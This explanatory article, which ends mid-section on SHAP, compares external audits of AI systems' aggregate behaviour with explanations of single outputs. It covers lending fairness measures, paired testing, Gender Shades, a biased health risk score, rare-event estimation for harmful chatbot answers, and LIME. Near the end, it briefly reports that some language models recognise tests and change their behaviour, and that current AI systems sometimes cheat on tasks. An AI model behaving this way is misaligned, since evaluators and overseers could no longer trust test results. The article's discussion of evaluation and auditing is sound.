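# External audits of AI systems' overall behaviour, compared with explanations of single outputs

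## What does an audit ask about an AI system, and what does an explanation ask?

In an external audit, people who do not work for an AI system's developer or operator examine the system against stated criteria, and they usually report how it behaves over a large number of cases. An explanation method gives an account of why the system produced one particular output. People use both because they cannot understand a machine-learning model just by reading its contents. A trained model can contain millions of numerical values that nobody chose by hand, and even its developers may be unable to trace how an input leads to an output.

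### One refusal and two thousand applications

A lender might use an AI model to decide on loan applications. If the model refuses a woman's application, she wants to know why, which is a question about a single case. A financial regulator wants to know whether the model refuses women more often than men among everyone who applied or might apply. The answer to the regulator's question describes aggregate behaviour, which is what a system does across a whole population of inputs, stated as a rate, a gap or a frequency.

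Suppose that 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply in a year, and that the model refuses 550 of the women and 400 of the men. The regulator can see a gap of 15 percentage points, but the applicant still does not know why she was refused. On a crude reading, 150 of the women would have been accepted if women were refused at the same rate as men, and the other 400 would have been refused anyway, but the two rates don't show which group she is in. Equal rates would not explain her refusal either, because a model that refused 400 women and 400 men could still have refused her after a clerk mistyped her income.

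Suppose a woman who was refused a loan is given a true explanation: her debts are too high for her income, and the model would have approved her if she had $4,000 less debt. She can act on that, but a regulator can do very little with it, because the same statement could be true at a lender that treats men and women alike or at one that refuses women far more often. The explanation could be true even if debt is the source of that gap. If the women who apply to this lender carry more debt relative to their income than the men do, a debt rule applied identically to everyone will refuse a larger share of them.

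*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) makes the same point about YouTube. In 2012, some uploaders tagged their videos as responses to popular topical clips so that the site's recommender would be more likely to show them next, and used thumbnails of their own cleavage to draw clicks. A viewer who gets one such recommendation after a political clip learns little from it, because it could have appeared for many reasons. Finding out whether the recommender regularly links politics to this material requires a systematic investigation.

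### What counts as an audit

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define auditing as the systematic evaluation of a system, often to determine whether it meets criteria set in advance. But the term is now used more loosely for almost any empirical study of an algorithm, even a routine test of accuracy, as Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) observe in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*.

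Writers also disagree about the word "external". Cen and Alur reserve it for an auditor whom the audited organisation hires, and put regulators, journalists and non-profits in a separate class of third parties. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, count researchers, civil society groups and government bodies as external too, and contrast them with a company's internal audit team. The wider sense suits a comparison with explanations because a hired firm and a newspaper, despite their different incentives, both stand outside the company and can ask about the system as a whole.

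An auditor can examine what a system does, or how a company builds and runs it. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since 2023, requires an audit of behaviour: employers may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. According to Cen and Alur, the city's rules require the auditor to calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, and how those rates compare. The EU AI Act relies more on audits of process. For some high-risk systems, it has a "notified body", an independent organisation that a member state designates, check the technical documentation, risk management and development procedures. Verma and colleagues add that this body may also test the system.

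A process audit of the lender would establish whether staff tested the model before using it, what data they trained it on and who handles complaints. The lender could refuse women far more often than men, or show no gap at all, whether it did these things well or badly.

Records of process can still expose a problem early. Cen and Alur recount that around 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of "likes". The company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An auditor with the design documents could have questioned the weighting years earlier. The comparison between audits and explanations mostly concerns audits of behaviour, though, because these, like explanations, start from what the model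 does with an input.

### Local and global explanations

The vocabulary of explanation is also unsettled. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt acknowledges that the field has no agreed boundaries between explanation, interpretability and transparency. He distinguishes a model's functionality (the calculations inside it) from its behaviour (the outputs that users and affected people see). Someone can explain a particular output by identifying the main influences on it, without knowing every weight and dependency in the model.

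Such an account is a local explanation, which covers one output for one input. The loan applicant might get one in either of two common forms. A feature attribution gives each item in her file a number for its contribution to her score. Her debt might have lowered the score by 0.20, for example, while her years in the same job raised it by 0.05. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the file that would have changed the decision, such as $4,000 less debt.

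A global explanation covers the model as a whole, or a large set of its outputs. It describes which features matter, how they interact and how they affect the result. Mittelstadt notes that a person can follow a model's complete logic only if the model is fairly simple, with few features and rules. A global explanation of a more complex model has to cover one part at a time or describe a simpler stand-in for the model.

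A description of a system's aggregate behaviour depends on whom the system is applied to, but a global explanation does not. The two are easy to confuse because both are about the whole system. At the lender, "debt counts for twice as much as income" describes the logic of a simple scoring model and stays true whoever applies. The model's 55% refusal rate for women, however, would fall if the same model were used in a city where women carry less debt. Sandvig and colleagues argue that auditors may not find discrimination by reading code, because the harm may lie in the combination of an algorithm with its data, and some algorithms may misbehave only on a particular dataset.

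### Levels of access

What an outsider can find out depends on how much access the operator gives them. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) sort access into levels, taking most of the terms from software security. With black-box access, the regulator can only send the lender's model made-up applications and observe the decisions. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals. For a neural network, that might mean some of its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) or the probabilities behind its final answer. White-box access lets the regulator examine the whole model, including its activations and weights (the values fixed by training), and train it further to see what that reveals.

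Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers material about the model (documentation, source code, training data and the findings of the developer's own tests) and technical help from the developer.

Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car. An auditor who also has the weights can inspect every component. Cen and Alur include source code and the training procedure in white-box access, but Casper and colleagues class them as outside-the-box access. An audit report that claims white-box access should therefore list what the auditors saw. Some audits require less access than any of these levels. In New York, the auditor works from records of the hiring tool's past decisions and uses test data only where the records are insufficient.

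These kinds of access don't correspond exactly to auditing and explaining. Someone with black-box access can partly explain the applicant's refusal by changing one entry in her file at a time and seeing whether the decision changes. An auditor with white-box access can search the activations for a tendency that no test has yet revealed. How much access auditors should have is a separate dispute.

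### From paired testers to platform audits

Audits of behaviour existed before the AI systems they now examine. Sandvig and colleagues trace the audit study to the US Department of Housing and Urban Development in the 1970s. Vecchione and colleagues trace it further back, to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups worked with researchers to document discrimination that civil rights statutes did not yet cover.

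HUD used paired tests, and Ross describes the steps in *Paired Testing and the 2000 Housing Discrimination Survey*. Researchers match a white tester and a minority tester on everything relevant to the transaction, assign them the same income and family status, and send both to ask about the same home. Each tester reports separately on how they were treated, and an independent third party compares the reports. In the spring of 1977, about 300 white and 300 Black testers in matched pairs looked for advertised housing in 40 metropolitan areas, according to HUD's *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (1979).

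One pair of testers proves little, because the white tester may have met a friendlier agent or arrived while the flat was still free. Ross therefore distinguishes two measures. The gross measure is the share of tests in which the white tester did better. The net measure subtracts the share in which the minority tester did better, which is used to estimate how often two visits differ by chance alone. In HUD's 1989 study, when Black and white testers asked whether an advertised rental was available, the gross measure was 17.2% and the net measure was 5.5%, so the Black tester did better in 11.7% of the tests.

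The net figure can also be wrong. If an agent keeps a white tester away from a flat in a minority neighbourhood because he is white, the subtraction removes real discrimination from the count. Researchers can avoid this by sending two white testers and one minority tester, because a difference in how the two white testers are treated cannot be due to race. Chance differences don't arise with a loan model that always returns the same decision for the same file, but they do with language models, which can answer the same prompt differently each time.

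Paired tests also miss policies like the lender's debt rule, because they detect only different treatment of similar people. Ross points out that the two testers may well fare the same when a firm applies a policy uniformly, even if the policy puts a minority group at a disadvantage without any business need.

By then there were two separate kinds of testing, one for the applicant's question and one for the regulator's. Enforcement testers gather evidence about one person's complaint, while research testers measure how common discrimination is. HUD says the two are kept strictly separate, so individual research testers do not see the results of their own tests and cannot bring legal action based on them. The findings may still lead an agency to investigate a wider pattern.

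Researchers began using paired tests to study hiring in 1989, when they ran about 150 in each of Chicago and San Diego to compare how employers treated Hispanic and white men. Researchers increasingly replaced live testers with fictitious résumés that differed in a name suggesting race or sex. In one well-known study that Vecchione and colleagues describe, researchers responded to more than 1,300 job advertisements and sent each employer four résumés.

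Sandvig and colleagues proposed using audit studies on online platforms. One of their five designs, the "sock puppet" audit, uses computer programs to impersonate users, much as earlier audits used fictitious applicants. They also recognized that the target would change. HUD wanted to learn about a market rather than any particular landlord, whereas an audit of a search engine is in practice an audit of one company, which may well fight it.

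*WEIRD Audits?* (2024), a review of 176 studies, found that the first platform audits, from 2012 to 2016, dealt with personalised results, price discrimination and the misrepresentation of groups. Only one of the 176 studies examined code. Auditors also examined classifiers. For example, ProPublica, a news organisation, reported racial bias in COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

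### From rule lists to activations

Explanation tools have a separate history in computer science. Some programs of the 1970s reasoned from hand-written rules, and MYCIN, a medical research prototype, could list the rules behind a diagnosis. Models that learn from data have no such list. Mittelstadt describes attempts, from the 1990s onwards, to imitate an opaque model with a simpler one, such as a single decision tree, and other methods that imitate it only for cases similar to a given one. Feature attributions and counterfactuals for classifiers like the lender's are part of the same effort to explain opaque models.

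A language model takes in free text rather than a list of features, so many researchers study its activations instead. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. She can hold many conversations as a declared conservative and as a declared liberal, and compare the answers. She can also train a small classifier (a probe) to tell from the chatbot's activations which kind of user is talking. If no classifier can tell them apart, they argue, she has stronger evidence against this kind of pandering than a collection of answers could provide. This depends on the quality of the probe, and they grant that such methods are still imperfect.

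The example is an audit that uses an explanation tool, and evaluators of language models now often want both an audit and an explanation. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a notice introducing the paper by Casper and colleagues, the evaluation company Apollo Research says it aims to establish that a system shows a behaviour and to understand why.

### Kinds of claim

Some scholars would give the refused applicant an audit instead of an explanation. Whether that would help her depends partly on the kind of claim she needs. In the lender's case, the claims might be as follows.

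| Kind of claim | In an external audit | In an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A rate | The model refuses 47.5% of all applicants. | No rate in a local explanation; a global one may list the features that most often lead to refusal. |
| A gap | The model refuses 55% of women and 40% of men. | Differences in debt account for most of the gap (a global explanation). |
| A cause | Among pairs of applications alike in everything but sex, the decision differs in 3% of pairs. | Her debt lowered her score more than any other item in her file. |
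| A remedy for one person | None directly; the lender may change the model for everyone. | With $4,000 less debt, the model would have approved her. |
| The absence of a behaviour | In 10,000 test applications, a change of first name never changed the decision. | A probe finds no trace of the applicant's first name in the model's activations. |

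## How does an outside audit measure a system's overall behaviour?

The regulator in the lending example found a gap of 15 percentage points by counting one year's decisions. Before counting, an auditor has to choose a property to measure, a population to measure it in, and a threshold for failure. These choices can affect the verdict as much as the data do. The auditor then draws or builds test inputs, runs them through the model, estimates the property from the outputs, and states how uncertain the estimate is.

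### Choosing the property, the population and the threshold

The simplest property to measure is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

gap = P(approved | man) − P(approved | woman)

Here P(approved | man) is the probability that the model approves a male applicant. The lender's model approves 60% of men and 45% of women, so the gap is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

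The impact ratio uses the same two rates but divides them:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

For women at the lender, the ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75. In a 2020 essay that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus explain how the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission applies such a ratio to hiring. Under its 80% (or four-fifths) rule, no group's acceptance rate should fall below 80% of the rate for the most-accepted group, so an employer with the lender's figures would not meet the rule.

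The gap and the ratio can give different impressions. A lender that approves 10% of men and 7% of women has a gap of only 3 points but a ratio of 0.70. Another that approves 98% of men and 94% of women has a ratio of 0.96, well above four-fifths, although it refuses women three times as often as men.

Neither measure takes account of whether the applicants would have repaid their loans. An error-rate gap does, because it compares only people with the same true outcome:

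error-rate gap = P(refused | woman who would repay) − P(refused | man who would repay)

When this gap is zero, the model meets a standard that researchers call equality of opportunity. The lender's model could meet it despite the 15-point gap in approvals, as in these invented figures:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 700 | 525 |
| Of these, approved | 560 (80%) | 420 (80%) |
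| Applicants who would not repay | 300 | 475 |
| Of these, approved | 40 (13.3%) | 30 (6.3%) |
| All approved, out of 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 450 (45%) |

The model wrongly refuses 20% of the creditworthy applicants in each group, so the gap in that error rate is zero. Among people who would not repay, its approval rate is 7 points higher for men than for women. An auditor could truthfully report a gap of 15, 0 or 7 points from the same 2,000 decisions.

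A model with a zero error-rate gap can still be unfair. Kusner and Loftus point out that bias can affect who is able to repay. If employers discriminate against disabled people, fewer disabled people will have the income to repay a loan, and equality of opportunity doesn't account for this. In practice, the lender's auditor also can't know whether refused applicants would have repaid.

The gap depends on who applies, so the auditor also has to specify the population. The regulator may care about last year's applicants, or about everyone who might apply if they did not expect a refusal. The lender's records cover only last year's applicants.

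Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, build the threshold into the property itself. They subtract a tolerance, η, from the size of the gap and count the model as compliant if the result is zero or less:

|P(approved | man) − P(approved | woman)| − η ≤ 0

The lender's model exceeds the limit by 5 points if the law allows a gap of 10, but complies if the law allows 20. An auditor cannot determine from data what η should be, so Cen and Alur leave the choice to policymakers.

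### Estimating the gap

With black-box access, the auditor can run a random sample of past applications through the model and record each decision. Goyal, Cen and Ho note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that a single query cannot measure the gap, which is a difference between two averages.

Suppose the auditor samples 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the model approves 600 of the men and 450 of the women. The estimated gap is 15 points, but another sample would give a slightly different figure. The usual 95% interval for a difference between two independent groups is

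(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people. For the lender, the square root comes to 0.022, so the interval is 15 ± 4.3 points, or about 10.7 to 19.3. If the auditor repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. (A regulator who cares only about those 2,000 decisions needs no interval, because the gap among them is exactly 15 points.)

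With 100 people in each group and the same approval rates, the interval runs from about 1 to 29 points. The regulator then knows that the model probably favours men, but not whether the difference is trivial or enormous. To halve the width of the interval, an auditor needs four times as many applications.

The impact ratio has its own interval. With 1,000 people per group, the standard method, which works on the logarithm of the ratio, gives about 0.69 to 0.82. So the same sample is good evidence that the gap exceeds 10 points, but it can't quite rule out a ratio of 0.80. An auditor who reported only "0.75, below four-fifths" would overstate what the data establish.

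An audit needs a rule for inconclusive data. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test whose starting assumption works like a legal presumption. If the auditor presumes compliance, the lender passes unless strong enough evidence shows a violation, but if the auditor presumes a violation, the lender has to prove that it complies. Suppose the law allows a gap of 10 points and the auditor has 100 people per group. The interval of 1 to 29 points contains 10, so the lender passes under the first presumption and fails under the second. With 1,000 people per group, the interval starts just above 10, so the lender fails under both.

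The presumption also affects how much evidence the auditor gets. Cen and Alur argue that a company has no incentive to hand over data if the auditor presumes compliance, since weak evidence leaves that presumption in place. If the auditor presumes a violation, the company needs to provide enough data to clear itself. The stricter presumption causes more false alarms, because some compliant companies will fail for lack of data.

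### Changing one attribute at a time

A 15-point gap in approvals could arise because the model responds to an applicant's sex or to something that differs between men and women, such as debt. A paired test, like those HUD used in housing, can distinguish between these causes. The auditor submits each application twice, changing only the applicant's sex.

Suppose the auditor does this with 1,000 applications and the decision differs in 30 pairs. In 25 of them the model approves only the man's version, and in 5 it approves only the woman's. The applicant's sex therefore changes the outcome for 3% of applications, and men have a net advantage of (25 − 5)/1,000, or 2 points. The interval for a paired difference depends mainly on the number of pairs that disagree:

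net difference ± 1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] ÷ n

With b = 25, c = 5 and n = 1,000, this gives about 0.9 to 3.1 points. Separate samples of 1,000 men and 1,000 women had a margin of error of more than 4 points, too wide to detect an effect of 2 points. Pairing is more precise because it compares each application with itself, so differences in income or debt between applicants do not affect the estimate. The regulator also learns that most of the 15-point gap comes from other differences between men's and women's applications.

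Cen and Alur report that in the résumé study with 1,300 job advertisements, résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical résumés with African-American-sounding names. Records of real decisions rarely allow such a clean comparison. If employers' ordinary hiring records had shown the same difference, the employers could have attributed it to qualifications.

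With a language model, whose answers vary by chance, the auditor has to submit each version repeatedly and compare the rates of approval.

A paired test can also understate discrimination. Kusner and Loftus describe a test of online treatment recommendations that uses two patient profiles, one with a name common among Americans of Chinese descent and the other with a name common among Americans of African descent. If the recommendations match, the researcher can rule out the name as a source of bias. But few other aspects of ethnicity are as easy to change, so the test may miss bias linked to them. Vecchione and colleagues note that researchers also find it difficult to signal only the characteristic they want to test. An employer, for example, may take a name as a clue to social class as well as race.

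A paired test covers only the stage at which the auditor submits the pair. Vecchione and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring. Only 13 of those studies followed candidates to a job offer. The rest stopped at the invitation to interview, although the analysis found substantial further discrimination after that point. Similarly, a lender's model could pass a paired test while the loan officers who act on its scores treat men and women differently.

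### Small and intersecting groups

An average over all women may hide a much worse result for some of them. Auditors therefore look at intersecting groups, such as the combinations of sex and ethnicity that New York City's hiring law covers. But each further division leaves fewer people in each group.

An auditor needs about 770 people in each of two groups to estimate the gap between their approval rates to within 5 percentage points when those rates are near 50%. If one group makes up 2% of applicants, a random sample needs about 38,000 applications to include enough of its members. Dividing 2,000 applicants by two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands gives 40 subgroups with an average of 50 people each. The margin of error for the gap between two subgroups of that size is about 20 points.

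Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. An auditor who runs 40 comparisons at the 95% level should expect about two of them to look significant even if the model treats everyone alike. The auditor can address this by deciding in advance which groups matter most or by confirming any surprising result on fresh data.

An auditor who can build the test inputs can include more people from small groups. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) did this in *Gender Shades*, which tested commercial software that labels a face as male or female. One existing set of test photographs, released by a US government agency, contained 500 people, of whom 4.4%, or about 22, were darker-skinned women. An error rate of 20% measured on 22 people has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

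Buolamwini and Gebru collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and with populations at opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers grouped the six types as "lighter" or "darker". The set contained about 270 darker-skinned women.

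In April and May 2017, they tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The products mislabelled these shares of the faces:

| Product | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

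The results for Face++ show why it matters to look at skin tone and gender together. Face++ mislabelled 16.5% of darker-skinned people, but nearly all of those errors were on women, and it made almost none on men. The 16.5% figure alone would suggest a general problem with darker skin.

Chance can't account for gaps this large. For a sample of about 270 darker-skinned women, the margin of error on IBM's 34.7% error rate is roughly 6 percentage points. But that margin assumes a random sample of faces, which official portraits of politicians are not. Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on ordinary photographs, which vary more in lighting and pose.

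They also checked whether worse photographs from the African parliaments could explain the errors. The South African portraits were comparable in resolution to the European ones and included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. On these portraits alone, the three products still mislabelled between 23.8% and 36.0% of the darker-skinned women. This makes photo quality an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't prove that skin colour caused the errors. The researchers suggest that darker skin may go together with facial shapes or styles of presenting gender that were less common in the companies' training data.

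All three companies released new versions within seven months. When researchers repeated the test in August 2018, the difference between the best- and worst-served groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 points for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. None of the companies had received the photographs, so they could not have trained their products on them. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, mislabelled 31.4% and 22.5% of the darker-skinned women. This suggests that public criticism led the companies it named to improve their products, though a before-and-after comparison of five companies can't rule out other explanations.

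### A bias that selection rates concealed

*Gender Shades* could use error rates because the researchers had a label for every face. A system is harder to audit when its measure of success is wrong. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial risk score that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as additional appointments and dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, health systems apply scores of this type to about 200 million people a year.

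The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and obtained data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for its care programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred patients above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

A check of demographic parity would have shown no bias against Black patients. If anything, the score seemed to favour them. Black patients accounted for about 12% of the patient-years in the data (one patient-year is one patient followed for one year) but 18% of the programme. Their average score was at the 52nd percentile, compared with the 50th for white patients.

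Obermeyer and colleagues asked a different question: were Black and white patients with the same score equally ill? They wrote the condition for an unbiased score as

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white]

where R is the risk score, H is a measure of the patient's health, and E[…] is the average among patients with that score. The condition failed. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients had to be sicker to reach the same score.

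This happened because the system predicted the cost of a patient's future care, and the hospital treated this as a prediction of need. Because Black patients had less access to care, health systems spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. The score could therefore predict costs well and still underestimate how ill Black patients were.

The researchers simulated a different selection to see how much this mattered. According to *Research Insights*, a summary from the US health-care foundation NIHCM, they brought in sicker Black patients from below the threshold until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They later offered free help to organisations that wanted to remove bias from their health algorithms.

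*Gender Shades* had access only to the products' outputs. Obermeyer and colleagues also had the score's inputs, the quantity its developers trained it to predict, and the patients' later health records. They doubt that outsiders without such data could have found the cause. They argue that outside audits can document a disparity, but that outsiders can usually only guess at its mechanism.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

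A few hundred tests are enough to detect an error rate of 20%. But Cen and Alur point out that an audit may also concern the worst case, such as the most harmful output a system gives to any input in some set. A random sample can estimate an average well and still miss the input that produces the worst output.

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions with some small probability p each time someone uses it. If the tests are independent, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that remains plausible, an auditor can ask when this chance falls to 5%:

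(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be 0.1%, which would mean 10,000 failures over 10 million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, an auditor needs 3 million tests without a failure.

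The rule also applies to small groups. The South African portraits in *Gender Shades* included about 27 lighter-skinned women, and none of the three products mislabelled any of them. Even so, each product's true error rate for such women could have been around 10%.

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and are independent. Three thousand rewordings of the same request are nearly the same test, so the true bound would be much higher. Users who look for ways around a chatbot's safeguards will also find failures that a sample of ordinary requests would miss.

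Dorman and Gillman argue in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) that events developers never saw in testing are likely to become prominent once huge numbers of people use a model. Researchers have tried to address this problem either by extrapolating from the riskiest inputs in a small test or by changing how they sample so that rare failures occur more often.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) took the first approach in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which developed the models they tested, so their study was not an external audit. They estimated how likely a prompt was to produce a harmful answer over many attempts, rather than recording whether it did so once. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 looks safe in an ordinary test, but they would count it as a 0.1% risk.

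Jones and colleagues then estimate how the risk grows among the most dangerous prompts. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts have at least a 10⁻³ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least a 10⁻² chance. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 3 to 2. They assume that it keeps falling by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The next values would be 1.33 and 0.89, so the riskiest 1 in 10,000 prompts would have at least a 4.6% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest 1 in 100,000 at least about 13%. In practice, they fit this trend to the ten highest-risk prompts in the test.

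If the prompts in actual use have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

In this formula, small risks add up over many prompts. If every prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, 10 million prompts are almost certain to produce at least one.

The researchers tried to predict whether Claude models from 2024 would give out information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the risk over 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure. Forecasts of the single most dangerous prompt were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

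A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety decision, but a clean test of 900 prompts would have given no forecast. The results are also limited because, in most of the experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword rather than judging whole answers. A fit to ten prompts can vary a lot between test sets, and the method assumes that people will use the same kinds of prompt in practice as in the test.

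Importance sampling is an example of the second approach. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses it to estimate the chance that a given prompt will produce a harmful answer. The researchers alter a model so that it gives harmful answers readily, sample from the altered version, and correct for the difference. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts and the altered one once in ten. If each harmful answer is 10,000 times less likely from the original, each one counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. A sample of 1,000 answers from the altered model would contain about 100 harmful ones, and 100 ÷ 10,000 ÷ 1,000 gives the correct rate of one in 100,000. Sampling from the original directly would take about 100,000 attempts to produce one failure.

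This works only if the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. The estimate will leave out any kind of harmful answer that the original gives but the altered model never does. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use only the original model. They begin many answers, check at intervals which partial answers seem to be heading towards a failure, and devote more of the sampling to continuing those. They report that this gives more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling.

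*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains that forecasting helps to anticipate when failures will appear as use grows, while direct estimation gives the probability of a particular rare event. Importance sampling also requires the probabilities that each model assigns to its answers, so an auditor who sees only the text of a chatbot's replies can't calculate the correction.

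### From test conditions to real use

Outside evaluators of language models rarely have time to run millions of tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses what AI models can do in biology, examined OpenAI's Astra model before its public release in 2026. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), OpenAI had agreed to five business days. SecureBio narrowed the scope of its assessment and ended up with four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

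A narrower scope limits which properties the evaluators can report on, and fewer tests leave wider intervals around their measurements. Even with more time, evaluators would still face the question of whether the test conditions match real use. Cen and Alur argue that a black-box audit records exactly how an AI system would behave in practice, whereas human staff can behave differently when they know that an auditor is watching. This claim is reasonable for a fixed lending model that receives the same applications in a test as in ordinary business, but much less convincing for recent language models, some of which can recognise a test and change their behaviour.

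Evaluators who work with these models are more cautious. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said each step from a single model to a complete system, and then to several AI agents working together, adds more sources of variation. Mallen still thinks the findings can be meaningful. He said evaluators now have fairly strong evidence that when current AI systems cheat on a task, they are not doing so to pursue some very long-term goal.

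Even for a simple classifier, an auditor and a company can disagree about which settings represent normal use. Vecchione and colleagues recount how the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, tested Amazon's face recognition product and found that it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers should have accepted only matches at 99% confidence or higher, as it recommended for public safety work. The ACLU had used the product's default of 80%, and replied that real users were likely to do the same.

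## How do explanation methods account for a single decision?

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations are widely used methods meant to show a refused applicant what in her file counted against her. They work on a finished model without changing it, so researchers call them post-hoc, or after-the-fact, explanations.

A lender with a very simple, invented model makes it possible to check each method by hand. It scores applicants with the formula

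score = 2 × income − debt + 1.5 × postcode index

and approves anyone who scores 0 or more. The postcode index is a rating of the area where the applicant lives. Each feature is in standard units, so 0 is the average among applicants and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The three features are independent of one another. One applicant has an income of 0.2, debt of 0.9 and a postcode index of −0.4. Her score is 0.4 − 0.9 − 0.6 = −1.1, and the lender refuses her. She doesn't know the formula.

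### LIME: a simple model fitted near the applicant

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which replaces a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be accurate for cases like the applicant's. The software makes many altered copies of her file and runs each one through the complicated model. It then fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few features, and counts the copies closest to her actual file more heavily. The feature weights in that sum are the explanation.

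In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, x is the applicant's file, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on the number of features. L measures how badly g imitates f near x:

L = Σ πₓ(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]², where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

The sum runs over the altered copies z, D(x, z) is the distance between a copy and the original file x, and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. When σ is small, copies that differ a lot from the original barely count.

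The lender's formula is already a weighted sum, so LIME would recover its weights of 2 for income, −1 for debt and 1.5 for the postcode index. Each weight is the amount the score changes when that feature increases by one unit.

When a model is less transparent, explaining a single decision can expose a problem that its accuracy doesn't show. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether posts came from a newsgroup about Christianity or one about atheism, and it was right 94% of the time. The explanation method LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Testing the classifier on more posts from the same collection would not have uncovered this, because the word predicted the newsgroup just as well in those posts.

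Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two cases where LIME fails. LIME explains a decision about an image by switching patches of the image on and off. It can't explain a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro", because the tint is in every patch. It also fails if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, because no weighted sum will imitate the model well there. The software can measure how well the weighted sum g fits the altered copies and report the fit with the explanation.

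### SHAP: dividing the score among the features

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is based on the game theory problem of how to divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treat the features as the players. The payoff is the difference between an applicant's score and a baseline, usually the model's average score.

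The calculation begins with an applicant about whom nothing is known, whose expected score is the baseline. It then fills in the real applicant's features one at a time and records how much the expected score changes at each step. The size of a step can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders:

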